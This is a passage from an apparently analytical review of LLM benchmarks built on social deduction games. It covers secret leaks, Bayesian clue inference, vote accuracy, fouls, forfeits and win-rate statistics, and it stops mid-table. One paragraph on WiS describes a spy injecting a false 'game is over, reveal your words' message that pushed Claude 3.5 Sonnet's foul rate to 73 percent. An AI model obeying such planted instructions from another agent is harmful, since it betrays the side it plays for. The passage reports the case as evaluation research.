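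A caught Chameleon guesses the word after the discussion, so these leaks can decide the game. In games where no clue had given the word away, it guessed right 63 percent of the time if a Citizen had named the word in the discussion and 15 percent if nobody had. Some of this gap probably comes from which models were playing. GPT-4o named the word in nearly every game, so the games without a leak came mostly from other models, whose clues may have been less informative. A good guesser can often work out the word from clues alone, such as "rugby" from "scrum", "ruck" and "lineout". In Karabag and colleagues' games, GPT-4o's Chameleon guessed right 91 percent of the time without any discussion.

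The prompt may also have contributed to the leaks. It lists the Chameleon among the players in the discussion, and the transcript includes the Chameleon's messages, but, as He and colleagues acknowledge, nothing warns the Citizens that the Chameleon reads theirs. A careful player would work this out from the rules, so the leaks do show a failure, but adding a one-sentence warning might prevent many of them. The 96 percent figure is a poor estimate of how often GPT-4o would reveal a secret after a clear warning.

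### Leak rates in Spyfall

In SocialGym's Spyfall, six of the ten models named the shared location in 19 to 82 percent of their games on the majority side. The range is 11 to 78 percent without the games where a player only repeated the location after the spy had said it.

Wibowo and colleagues found much lower leak rates for most models in Multicultural Spyfall. They counted a leak when a player on the majority side explicitly revealed the secret place or food in a question or answer.

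| Model | English | Indonesian | Chinese | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 1.8% | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 37.1% | 29.6% | 13.6% |

Their prompt probably explains some of the difference from SocialGym. It tells the majority side to be extremely subtle and gives examples of bad play, such as mentioning a "patient" when the place is a hospital. Qwen3-8B never leaked in English under these instructions, while the larger Qwen3-32B was one of SocialGym's six frequent leakers. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

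The effect of language is less clear than it appears in the table. The English games used only generic places such as a beach or a bank, while games in the other languages also used local places and foods. Qwen3-8B leaked most in Chinese, a language that makes up much of its training data, so weak command of the language can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 8B leaked least in Egyptian Arabic, where it had its worst results overall. It also forfeited many games through badly formatted replies, and games that end early leave less time for leaks.

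Explicit leaks are easy to count, but the count misses most of what a spy can learn. With generic places in English, five of the six models almost never named the place, yet spies who made a guess picked the right one from a list of 30 67 percent of the time.

A leak does more harm in Multicultural Spyfall, where the spy can win by naming the place, than in SocialGym's version, where it only helps the spy blend in. Leaks also do less harm in Who is the Spy, where players can benefit from being more open. Wei, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games*, prompt players to start with the most prominent features of their word, then add features that nobody has mentioned, within a word limit that keeps them from revealing too much. They report that their prompts for describing words and judging other players' descriptions greatly raised the majority side's win rate.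 In Chameleon, starting with the most prominent features would often reveal the secret to the opponent.

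## Working out who holds what from the conversation

In Who is the Spy, players start out knowing one of two secret words and have to guess the other from clues that sound slightly wrong for their own. They also have to work out who holds the other word, whether their own word is the odd one, and what the other players now believe. A clue is evidence about its speaker's word only if it fits one of the two words better than the other. Werewolf has no secret words, but players face similar problems with claims, accusations and votes.

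### Updating on a clue

Suppose that a player in a four-player game knows it is a civilian and has guessed the spy's word. Before anyone speaks, each of the other three is the spy with probability 1/3. One of them gives a clue that a player would give with probability 0.30 if it held the shared word and 0.10 if it held the other word. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the speaker is the spy is now

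> (1/3 × 0.10) / (1/3 × 0.10 + 2/3 × 0.30) ≈ 0.14

Suspicion of each of the other two players rises to 0.43. If the clue were equally likely under both words, suspicion of the speaker would stay at 1/3, however well the clue fitted the civilian's own word. For example, "You need it when the weather turns" describes an umbrella well, but it describes a raincoat just as well, so it doesn't help the civilian work out which word the speaker has.

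Players don't usually know their own side, which makes the problem harder. Each player has a 1/4 chance of being the spy at the start. Suppose that a listener hears a clue that is three times as likely under some other word as under its own. Either the speaker is the spy or the listener is, and the clue supports both explanations equally. If the remaining clues fit both words equally well, the probabilities are:

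| Clues that point to a different word | Chance that the listener is the spy | Chance for each player who gave such a clue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | – |
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 56% | 19% |
| 3 | 75% | 8% |

*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) prints a strategy for this game, written by a GPT model, that comes close to this. If only one player conflicts with the listener, the listener can't yet tell which of them is the odd one out. If two or more do, the listener should conclude that it is the odd one out. The first part is right, but the second is too strong unless the clues could not possibly describe the listener's word.

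A fixed question set could test the arithmetic in this problem by giving the probabilities in the prompt and 0.14 in the answer key. In a game, a player also has to estimate the 0.10 and the 0.30, which depend on how its opponents choose their clues. A spy that has recognized its role will look for clues that fit both words, so its clues will carry little information about which word it holds.

### Questions to the spy in SpyGame

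In *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Liang and colleagues tested these inferences directly. Using records of their SpyGame matches, in which the model under test is always the spy, they questioned the model after the first round of clues, before anyone had voted.

For the first-order questions, the model had to guess every player's word and name exactly one spy, possibly itself. For the second-order questions, it had to predict which word and side the other players would attribute to it. The three hosts' own guesses served as the answer key.

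| Model | Own side | Others' words | Others' sides | Word others attribute to it | Side others attribute to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Davinci-002 | 20% | 22% | 72% | 27% | 47% |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 14% | 25% | 72% | 35% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 23% | 17% | 77% | 37% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 38% | 72% | 35% | 67% |

The models named their own role correctly in 14 to 23 percent of cases, while picking one of the four players at random would give 25 percent. With 100 games per model, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so most of these results are consistent with guessing.

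The scores for the others' sides are much higher, at 72 to 77 percent, but random naming would score 75 percent. All three of the others are civilians, so a model that wrongly accuses one of them still gets the other two right. GPT-4's 72 percent follows from its 17 percent on its own side.

GPT-4 did better at guessing the others' words. Its 67 percent on the last question is harder to interpret, because a model that always answered "civilian" would be right whenever the hosts took it for one, and Liang and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

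GPT-4 also won the most games, so its lead probably didn't come from identifying itself as the spy. Guessing the other word may have helped, since GPT-4's win rate dropped slightly without that step. Liang and colleagues think that without a guess, it described its own word too precisely. Guessing can help even a spy that misidentifies itself as a civilian, because a clue that fits both words is safe for either side.

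An ordinary written question could test whether a model can find the odd word in a set of clues, but nobody could have written the answers to the second-order questions in advance, because the hosts' beliefs depended on the clue the spy had just given.

All four models are now very old, and newer ones sometimes recognize their position. In SocialGym's Undercover games, which have two spies, He and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was the only one of ten models to start describing the majority's word after hearing the other players. In one game, the civilians had "telescope" and GPT-5-mini's spies had "microscope". After a civilian mentioned an observatory, the first spy said it would use the object there to study the sky, and the spies won.

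Spies that blended in like this were eliminated in the first round 19 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for those that kept describing their own word. Only GPT-5-mini did this, so some of the difference may come from its general skill. All the models, including GPT-5-mini, were weak spies overall, partly because strong civilians cast 90 to 98 percent of their first-round votes against a spy.

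### Voting for a werewolf

Votes show what players concluded without anyone having to ask them. In 270 games of Werewolf, He and colleagues counted 2,082 daytime votes. A villager's vote was correct if it named a living werewolf. The random rate is the share of votes that would be correct if players chose among the living at random, and it varies with the number of players alive. The table shows five of the ten models.

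| Model | Villagers' votes on a werewolf | Random rate | First day | Second day | Werewolves' votes on their own partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 39% | 73% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 41% | 72% | 85% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63% | 40% | 59% | 74% | 9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 36% | 42% | 42% | 16% | 23% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16% | 43% | 20% | 5% | 36% |

Qwen3-1.7B did far worse than a player choosing at random. Poor inference alone would not explain this. Votes for dead players count as wrong, so a model that loses track of who is alive can fall below the random rate. As a werewolf, the model also cast 36 percent of its votes against its partner, even though the program had told it who its partner was. It seems to have had trouble using facts it already had, and a short written question about who is alive or who is on its team might have revealed this with less effort than a game.

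The stronger models improved on the second day, which He and colleagues attribute to the Seer's inspections and the record of earlier votes, since both give villagers more information. Selection probably contributes too, because most second-day votes come from games in which the village had already caught one werewolf. With two werewolves among six players, a village that expels a villager on the first day usually loses before the second. The weakest models did worse on the second day, but this is based on only about 20 votes each.

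To test whether the evidence came from discussion, He and colleagues replayed the same deals without it. The Seer still voted for a werewolf 60 percent of the time, but the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53 to 40 percent, about the random rate. The win rate of GPT-5-mini's villagers fell from 96 to 30 percent. A discussion turn also gives a model room to reason before voting, so the researchers replaced it with a private reasoning turn. GPT-5-mini's villagers then won only 22 percent of their games, so the extra reasoning did not make up for losing what the other players said.

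Vote accuracy in SocialGym measures the whole team. One model plays all the villagers, so GPT-5-mini's villagers get reports from a GPT-5-mini Seer, while Qwen3-1.7B's rely on a much weaker one. A written question with a fixed transcript would give every model the same evidence and test only how well the model interprets it. It would not test whether a model playing the Seer shares what it knows, or whether the villagers believe it.

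Accuracy in one game is also a poor predictor of accuracy in another. In Undercover, GPT-5-mini put 99 percent of its votes on a spy. In Insider, where one player secretly knows a word that the whole group is trying to guess, it found the hidden player only 27 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random voting. The citizens played by GPT-5-mini were good at finding the word together, so a correct guess didn't give the hidden player away.

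### What an accusation does to a belief

Much of the evidence in Werewolf comes from players who may be lying. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models believe these players. Yang, Wu and colleagues generated 200 seven-player games and collected 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another of being a werewolf. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, labeled the messages and agreed with human labels on 144 of 150.

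For each message, the tested model takes the place of a surviving village-side player. It reads what that player could have seen up to that point and rates the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf). It then reads the accusation, along with its own earlier ratings, and reports how much each belief has shifted, again from −3 to +3.

Yang and colleagues tested 40 configurations of open-weight models, including some models with reasoning both on and off, and added six closed frontier models in a preliminary experiment. Larger models were better at telling werewolves from villagers before the accusation. On average, models with up to 4 billion parameters rated true werewolves 0.80 points higher than true villagers. The gap was 1.31 points for models with at least 30 billion parameters and 2.01 points for the frontier models.

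The next table covers only accusations by werewolves. A positive number means that the player became more suspicious.

| Earlier view of the accuser | Accused, open models | Accuser, open models | Accused, frontier models | Accuser, frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.96 | −0.52 | +0.81 | −0.55 |
| Neutral | +0.53 | −0.40 | +0.05 | +0.43 |
| Distrusted | +0.14 | −0.14 | −0.62 | +0.87 |

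When open models trusted the accuser, they shifted by almost the same amount whether the accuser was a villager (+0.94) or a werewolf (+0.96). Yang and colleagues see this as a failure to consider that a trusted player might be lying. The similar shifts are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because the observer can't see the accuser's role and, under Bayes' rule, it should believe a player it has reason to trust. Any mistake may have come earlier, when the model decided to trust a werewolf.

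The bottom row, where the accuser is a likely werewolf, is more revealing. A werewolf has little reason to accuse its partner, so the accusation should make the accused look more innocent. The frontier models' judgments shifted in that direction. The open models, on average, still became slightly more suspicious of the accused and slightly less suspicious of the accuser. Those with at least 30 billion parameters did better, becoming less suspicious of the accused (−0.12) and more suspicious of the accuser (+0.47).

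The seven-point scale does not measure probabilities, so nobody can calculate how much a rating should have shifted. Showing a model its earlier rating may also make it less likely to change that rating.

The narrator in the parcel item is always right, so the item cannot test whether a model discounts an unreliable source. But the belief-shift test is also a fixed set of prompts, since every model reads the same messages. Written questions can cover unreliable speakers if they include enough conversation for the model to judge those speakers. They still don't show whether a model would vote according to the belief it reports.

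### A player who wants to look suspicious

In ordinary Werewolf, a villager can do well by voting for whoever looks most suspicious, without thinking about what anyone wants. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) makes this strategy unreliable by adding a Jester, who wins only if the others vote it out, in which case the villagers and the werewolves both lose. A player who behaves suspiciously may now be a werewolf, whom the villagers should vote out, or the Jester, whom everyone else should keep in the game.

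The game has ten players: six villagers, a Doctor, two werewolves and the Jester. Mittal removed the Seer, whose inspections would give the villagers reliable information. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B each played all the roles in 20 games. In half of these, the Jester could read lessons the model had written after earlier games. The Jester won 55 percent of the 60 games, the villagers 37 percent and the werewolves 8 percent. The Jester's win rate ranged from 30 to 70 percent across the six conditions, each of which had only ten games.

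For comparison, Mittal ran GPT-4.1 with an extra villager in place of the Jester. The villagers won all 11 of these games, compared with 35 percent of matching games with the Jester. Mittal concludes that the perfect score in ordinary Werewolf had hidden an inability to reason about a third party's goals.

The werewolves' play supports this. They know who their partner is, so a suspicious player who isn't their partner must be the Jester or an innocent villager. If they help expel the Jester, they lose the game at once. Yet GPT-4.1's werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day in 13 of 20 games, even though their instructions warned that a suspicious player might be the Jester.

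The villagers' results are harder to interpret. Mittal had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the finished transcripts and identify the roles. It labeled the Jester correctly 25 percent of the time, which is chance with four roles. Mittal concludes that nothing in the transcripts distinguishes a Jester from a werewolf. If so, even a villager who reasoned perfectly would often have expelled the wrong player, and much of the fall from 100 to 35 percent reflects a harder game. But DeepSeek-V3.1 might have missed signs that a better reader would notice.

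A written question about the Jester would probably not have revealed the werewolves' mistake. A model asked whether a werewolf should vote for someone who wins by being expelled could find the answer in its instructions. In the game, it had to remember the warning while the other players were accusing the Jester.

### Inferring a side, then acting on it

The werewolves' mistake is an example of a wider gap between knowing something and using it. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow this gap by making the inference a separate step. Their game, Undercover-V, is a version of Who is the Spy with six players, one of whom is the spy. It bans descriptions that contradict the speaker's assigned word, a rule that would have ruled out GPT-5-mini's trick with the microscope.

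One study compared three ways of prompting the same models. The simplest agent goes straight from the clues to a description or a vote. The second first infers which side every player is on, including itself, and then acts on that. The third also uses Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks logical proofs, to test whether the other players' clues are consistent with its own word. This third agent keeps a guess at the other side's word and revises it after each vote.

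In a tournament among the three types of agent, with four language models, the spies won 9.58, 13.75 and 17.08 percent of their games, matching 23, 33 and 41 wins out of 240. The difference between the first and second types could easily be chance, while the difference between the first and third is about 2.4 standard errors. All three won less often than a spy would if everyone voted at random, since that spy would win 1/3 of six-player games without ties.

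Quan and colleagues also give each player an attributional score, meant to measure how well the player infers intentions. They convert sentences into numerical vectors and compare a player's descriptions with written definitions of the two words. The score is higher when the descriptions are closer to the civilians' word than to the spy's, and when they resemble what the other players have said. A spy could therefore score well by paraphrasing the other players without inferring anything about them. Asking players directly which word the others hold, as in SpyGame, is a better test of inference.

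*Position* (2024) argues that existing theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken. It distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to act well on those predictions. When models played simple games against simple partners, either ability could be poor when the other was good. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares acting badly on a good prediction to correctly predicting that an opponent will play rock and then playing scissors.

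Written questions can detect part of this gap if they cover behavior. SimpleToM pairs 1,147 short stories with questions about whether a character is aware of a hidden fact and what the character will do next. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), the frontier models in the original SimpleToM study scored above 95 percent on awareness and below 50 percent on behavior, where guessing between the two options would give 50 percent. The awareness questions alone would have looked saturated. Even the behavior questions require a model to predict someone else's action rather than choose its own.

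A model's answers also may not reveal what it has worked out. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read hidden facts about a game from the internal activations of three open-weight models. In Chameleon, the probes identified the Chameleon more accurately than the models did when asked. The models' own answers were more accurate for the secret word, although the researchers had to use a cruder method of reading the activations for the word.

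The researchers train the probes on games whose right answers they know, so the probes can detect information that a model contains but never uses. This fits Sobotka and colleagues' finding that adding the decoded beliefs to the prompt did not consistently improve the models' results. They attribute part of the weakness to the step from belief to action, which questions about beliefs alone would not test.

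More capable models seem to be more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used transcripts of Werewolf games from Kaggle, medical cases, and descriptions of social science experiments. They gave a model 16 different prompts for each one. For Werewolf, they sometimes asked how likely it was that a certain player was the werewolf, and sometimes asked for a decision, such as whether to vote that player out if this were the last round.

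Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from the probability questions predicted the decisions well, and a belief inferred from the decisions predicted the probability answers well. Weaker models were much less predictable. A model with consistent answers can still be wrong about who the werewolf is. The models also answered hypothetical questions about recorded games, so no other player could respond to their votes.

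## Repetition, illegal moves and forfeits

A player that correctly identifies the spy can still lose if the program can't read its vote. An invalid action, or foul, is an output that breaks the game's rules or format, such as a repeated clue or a vote for someone who has already left the game. How often models commit fouls and how the program handles them can affect the results as much as how well the models reason.

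### Why clues may not repeat

Every description in SpyGame has to be unique, according to *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models*, and most other versions of Who is the Spy have a similar rule. Without it, the spy could copy another player's clue. In a game with one spy, that player is a civilian, so the clue probably fits the civilians' word, even if the spy doesn't know that word. If civilians copy as often as the spy does, a copied clue gives the other players no evidence about who the spy is.

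Under the ban, each clue has to add something, and two words have only so much in common. Suppose that the words are "umbrella" and "raincoat" again, and that the players can think of six things that are true of both:

1. You need it in bad weather.
2. It keeps you dry.
3. It is waterproof.
4. It drips on the floor when you come home.
5. People keep it near the front door.
6. It folds up small enough for a bag.

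In the version of the game in *GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four players each give one clue in each of two rounds before anyone votes. The first six clues use up the six attributes that the two words share, so the seventh has to fit only one of the words. If the spy gives it, "It has sleeves" will expose the spy. If a civilian gives it, "The wind can turn it inside out" reassures the other civilians but also helps the spy work out their word.

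With six players, as in WiS, the seventh clue is the first of the second round. In SpyGame's four-player version, one player leaves after the first round, so the seventh clue is the last of the second. A spy who speaks early may never have to give a clue that separates the two words, and the spy stays safe longer when the words have more in common. The result therefore depends partly on the speaking order and the word pair.

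The count shows how long players can go without giving a clue that distinguishes the two words, but they often give one earlier. A spy who has guessed the other word can also describe that word, unless the rules forbid clues that contradict the spy's own word.

In Who is the Spy, a true description is a foul if another player has already given it, whereas a correct answer in a fixed question set stays correct however many models give it. A player therefore has to keep track of earlier clues and know enough about its word to give a new one. *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces CK-Arena, a benchmark that uses the game to test this knowledge, including how well models know the features of concepts and the differences between similar ones.

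### How to catch a repeat

The simplest method is to compare each clue's text with that of every earlier clue. Exact matching catches a second "It keeps you dry" but misses "It stops you from getting wet", or even the same clue with one word added. But it never rejects a new clue by mistake, and anyone can reproduce the result.

A program can also compare meanings. It converts each clue into a numerical vector and rejects the clue if its cosine similarity to an earlier one is above some threshold. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. This method catches many paraphrases, but clues about the same object tend to have similar vectors even when they say different things, such as "You open it when the rain starts" and "You close it when the rain stops". A threshold lenient enough to accept both clues would also let paraphrases through.

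The scoring in Undercover-V makes this conflict worse. Quan and colleagues forbid repeated clues, but part of their attributional score rewards similarity to the other players' descriptions. A player does best on that part by coming as close to repeating a clue as the rules allow.

The third method is to have other language models judge the statements. In CK-Arena, several strong models from different families score every statement from 0 to 1 for novelty and for how well it fits the speaker's concept. The program filters out statements that fail on either score. Xu and colleagues also had people review some of the judges' scores, and the reviewers corrected 3.1 percent of all scores.

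A judge model can recognize that "keeps you dry" and "stops you from getting wet" mean the same thing. But two judges could reasonably disagree about whether "waterproof" adds anything to "keeps you dry". The low correction rate is reassuring if people checked every score, but less so if they checked only a few. Using a judge also means the rules alone no longer determine the result.

### Fouls and repetition in practice

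In WiS, a player commits a foul by repeating any earlier description, saying its own word or failing to reply within ten seconds. After each round of descriptions, a judge checks for fouls, and offenders leave the game before the vote. A vote for anything other than a listed name only counts as an abstention.

Hu and colleagues measure how often an agent breaks the rules when giving clues, which they call the foul rate. In a baseline test, the rate was zero for all four models they compared: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then had the spy add a message to its clue telling the other players that the game was over and they should reveal their words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's foul rate rose to 73 percent and Qwen2.5-72B's to 5 percent, while the other two stayed at zero.

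The samples were small. Qwen2.5-72B's foul rate of 5.26 percent is what one foul in 19 would give. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's increase is still far too large to be chance, so a foul rate depends on the opponents as well as the model. Tricking a civilian into a foul helps the spy, because it removes an opponent without a vote.

Models also repeat themselves without any encouragement. Lyu and colleagues trained small models on mathematics and games, and noticed during testing that the model kept giving very similar or identical descriptions from turn to turn. They added instructions to choose a new angle in every round, such as the object's effect, form, symbolism or use, and to keep each new description low in "semantic similarity" to the player's earlier ones. They also instructed the player not to call its word a "process" again, presumably because the model had done so too often.

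The added prompt covers only a player's own earlier clues, so it does not stop one player from copying another. It also changes what the game tests, because a model that varies its clues when given detailed instructions might not do so with only the ordinary rules.

### What a program can do with an invalid action

An action is invalid if the program can't find a move in the reply or if the move is illegal. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 62 percent of mistakes were replies the program could not interpret, and 38 percent were illegal moves. In the MindGames final of Secret Mafia, about 80 percent of failures were unreadable replies and 20 percent were illegal moves. In Codenames, where one partner gives the other one-word clues to words on a board, every recorded failure in the final was an illegal clue.

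A program can respond in four main ways, and the choice affects what a win means.

Under a **retry** rule, the program explains why a move was illegal and asks the model again. This keeps the game going for the other players, so the winner is more likely to be the better player. But some models can't use the second chance. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which adds both the failed move and the referee's message to the transcript, and notes that language models are known to get stuck repeating rejected moves.

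*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) measured how often models recover from rejected moves in Chinese chess. Twelve models played endgames from winning positions against a chess engine, and a model lost if it made more than three illegal moves in a row. In the harder of two settings, which did not show the updated board, the two most error-prone models recovered from under 5 percent of their rejected moves. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovered from at least 88 percent.

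**Default move.** The program replaces the invalid action with a legal one. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which tests models on a card game, uses a random legal move and counts each replacement. The replacements hardly affected its results, since Gemma-4-31B made 21 illegal moves in 135,319 decisions and Qwen3-30B made none.

A default can matter much more when it is a good or bad move. In the MindGames version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players choose whether to cooperate with or betray each opponent, the default is to cooperate. An agent that produces only nonsense therefore always cooperates. An opponent that betrays it gets five points while it gets none, so a win may show only that the winner benefited from another agent's formatting errors.

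A game can eliminate the offender and let the others continue, as WiS does. In a team game, this also punishes the offender's teammates. Secret Mafia has two mafia members and four players on the village side, and the mafia win once they are half of the survivors. If the mafia kill a village player on the first night and another is then eliminated for invalid votes, each side has two players left and the mafia win without having to persuade anyone.

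An illegal clue in Codenames ends the game at once, and the offender's team loses. The clembench dialogue games also stop after a violation, but they are scored differently. *Clembench* (2023) reports the share of games a model completes, the average quality of its play in those games, and the product of the two. A model that completes 60 percent of its games with a quality of 80 scores 48, and so does a more reliable but weaker player that completes 96 percent with a quality of 50. Readers need both separate numbers to tell them apart.

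One unreadable vote in a six-player game can change the result for all six players, whereas an unreadable answer in a fixed question set lowers only that model's score, by 0.2 percentage points on a 500-item test.

### The MindGames audit

The MindGames organizers checked the logs of their 2025 contest to see how much such errors had affected the results. In the table from *MINDGAMES*, an error is any invalid action, including those that the program corrected or let the player retry.

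| Game | After an invalid action | Final games | With an error, open ladder | With an error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Replaced by "cooperate" | 1,012 | 0% | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | One retry, then a loss | 1,491 | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Codenames | Illegal clue ends the game | 879 | 85.4% | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | One retry for a vote, then elimination; special night actions corrected | 882 | 77.9% | 50.3% |

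The organizers point out that the Prisoner's Dilemma had no errors partly because of the automatic correction. In Codenames, all 339 errors in the final were clues that gave away a word on the board. In Secret Mafia, 399 errors were invalid moves and 45 were attempts by the Doctor to protect an eliminated player.

The error rate was even higher among the small open-weight models, which had their own division. The top Secret Mafia agent there, from the team RLGaming, made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129. Most of these errors did not stop play, but 61 of the agent's games ended because of another player's error. The second-placed agent made errors in 10 of its 132 games, and other players made them in 131. The third-placed agent made no errors in 106 games, while other players made them in 105.

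A few agents caused much of this. The fifth-placed agent, Phoenix, made errors in 111 of its 132 games. The seven ranked agents in the division filled 798 seats, enough for 133 games, so Phoenix probably played in nearly all of them. Other players made errors in 92 of Phoenix's games, or about 70 percent.

The organizers call the effect an error-survival confound, meaning that an agent can rise in the ranking by staying in the game while others fail. RLGaming's agent won 73 percent of its games, or about 95. Another player's error ended all but 69 of its games, so at least 26 of its wins must have come in games that ended this way. The true number could be much higher. However, the counts appear to treat all five other players as opponents, including teammates, and a teammate's forfeit would have hurt the agent's chances.

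Secret Mafia games that ended early lasted under three turns on average, compared with an expected 8 to 12. Few players would have had time to build a case against a suspect or defend a lie.

The organizers propose two warning signs for other contests: errors occur in more than roughly 30 percent of games, and the median game that ends early stops before half its expected length. If both are present, they recommend reading the ranking as a measure of robustness to other players' failures rather than of strategic skill. Secret Mafia shows both signs. Codenames exceeds the error limit, but its failed games got through a larger share of their normal length, and the organizers consider its ranking a mixture of skill and error avoidance.

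These thresholds are rules of thumb, because the organizers chose them after looking at the same four games. They also apply to a game as a whole, so they can miss a serious problem with one agent. Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide troops among battlefields, easily passes the first test with an error rate of 8.5 percent. Corleone, the fourth-placed small agent, won about 73 of its 183 games there, but 71 of those wins were forfeits, in which the opponent made two invalid moves in a row. It won only about two of the 112 games that reached a normal finish. All 71 forfeits seem to have come from a single agent, which forfeited 77 of its 79 games.

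### Are the rules part of the test?

Some rule-breaking reveals a weakness that a game should expose. A Doctor who tries to protect a dead player has lost track of who is alive, and would probably reason badly about the votes too. A Codenames player who names a word on the board has failed at the game's central task, hinting at a word without saying it. Breaking the ban on repeated clues also reveals a weakness, because obeying it requires a player to follow what the others have said.

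A missing square bracket, by contrast, is weak evidence about whether a player can detect a lie, and a few lines of code around the model can often prevent it. The MindGames team with the two-part GPT-5-mini agent reported that the agent took no invalid actions. Error rates also fell between the open ladder and the final in every game that had any errors. Better code probably explains part of the drop, but the final also excluded many of the weaker entries.

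How a program presents a game can also have a large effect on the results. When Chai and colleagues showed models the current board and a list of legal moves after every turn, the models lost an average of 2.7 percent of games through invalid or missing commands. When the researchers withheld this information, that figure rose to 27.6 percent and the average win rate fell from 4.2 to 1.8 percent.

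The two settings also had different prompts, so the drop in wins isn't clear evidence that the models can't keep a board in mind. Chai and colleagues also tested the two strongest models on positions they had already won with the board in view. With the original prompt but no board updates or extra commands, GPT-5.5 won 38 percent of these games, compared with 40 percent when it had both. It won 10 percent in the full version of the harder setting. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the prompt and the feedback rather than from the missing board.

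Obeying the rules and playing well are at least partly separate abilities. In the easier Chinese chess setting, Chai and colleagues let models try out lines of play on a copy of the board. DeepSeek V3.2 did this in 352 games and produced at least one fully legal line in 292 of them, but it won only 0.3 percent of its games in that setting. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Qwen3-30B never made an illegal move but won exactly half its games against a player that moved at random.

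*Legal Is Not Good* (2026) separates the two more directly, using a new strategy game. When two small models could answer in free text, about 98 percent of their decisions were invalid. Each invalid decision ended the turn, and the models won no games. Restricting the same models to legal moves eliminated these errors, but they still lost every game against a simple rule-based player and most of their games against random play, which the researchers had predicted they would beat.

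The restricted versions beat the free-text versions, winning 41 of 50 games with one model and 38 of 50 with the other. These wins are weak evidence of skill, because the free-text players hardly ever managed to act. Without the games against random play, the restricted models would have looked much more capable than they were.

A high rate of illegal moves can also make a model's strategy difficult to interpret, as it did for Qwen-2.5-7B in *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which uses positions from the board game Ludo. About 40 percent of that model's moves were illegal, compared with under 1 percent for the best models. It made no illegal moves in positions where it only had to choose between bringing out a new piece and moving one already on the board. Its errors came from the more complicated positions, so discarding the illegal moves would make it look better than it is.

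The MindGames organizers recommend reporting games without errors separately, along with how often each agent forfeits and how often its opponents do. This is more informative than a single win rate, but there can be very few error-free games to report. Each of the top three small agents in Secret Mafia played only one game in which nobody made an error. Excluding only the games that ended in a forfeit would keep 65 of RLGaming's 130 games, but many of those still contain errors that the program had corrected.

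## Turning wins into a rating

A game benchmark has to combine hundreds of wins, losses and forfeits into one score per model. The simplest method is to count wins. More complicated methods correct for weak opponents, short records or duplicate entries, and each relies on assumptions about how results between different pairs of models are related.

### Win rates

> win rate = games won / games played

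A win rate gives every game the same weight, whoever the opponents were. That is fair when the models face the same opponents equally often, as in SpyGame, but it can mislead on an open ladder. Wibowo and colleagues found that in Multicultural Spyfall, all five other models beat Llama 3.1 8B more than 75 percent of the time. An agent that often met Llama would look stronger than it was.

Luck also matters. In SpyGame, GPT-4 won 33 of its 100 games as the spy and GPT-3.5-Turbo won 21. If the games are independent, the standard error of the difference is

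> √(0.33 × 0.67/100 + 0.21 × 0.79/100) ≈ 0.062

or 6.2 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the 12-point gap, which is roughly 0 to 24 points. The results are therefore compatible with anything from no real difference to a lead twice as large. To narrow the margin to 5 points either way, each model would have to play about 600 games.

Two models that answer the same 100 questions are often easier to compare, because they tend to get the same hard questions wrong. Suppose one model is right on 18 questions that the other misses and wrong on 6 that the other gets right. The gap is again 12 points, but the interval is about 3 to 21. SpyGame gives every spy the same word pairs, so some of this advantage may carry over, but the randomness of play weakens it, because the same model can win with a word pair in one game and lose with it in the next.

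### Points in WiS

Points can give credit for more than the final result. In WiS, the scores that Hu and colleagues give also depend on how long the spy survives and who votes correctly. An agent starts with 100 points and pays one to enter each game, so after N games its total is

> total = 100 + (sum of its N game scores) − N

The formula assumes that the organizers have chosen sensible values for an early catch, a late catch and a correct vote, and different values could change the ranking. The results below are for six of the ten models that Hu and colleagues compared, with the same prompt for each.

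| Model | Win rate | Average score per game | Average gain after the entry fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 3.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.0% | 2.47 | 1.47 |
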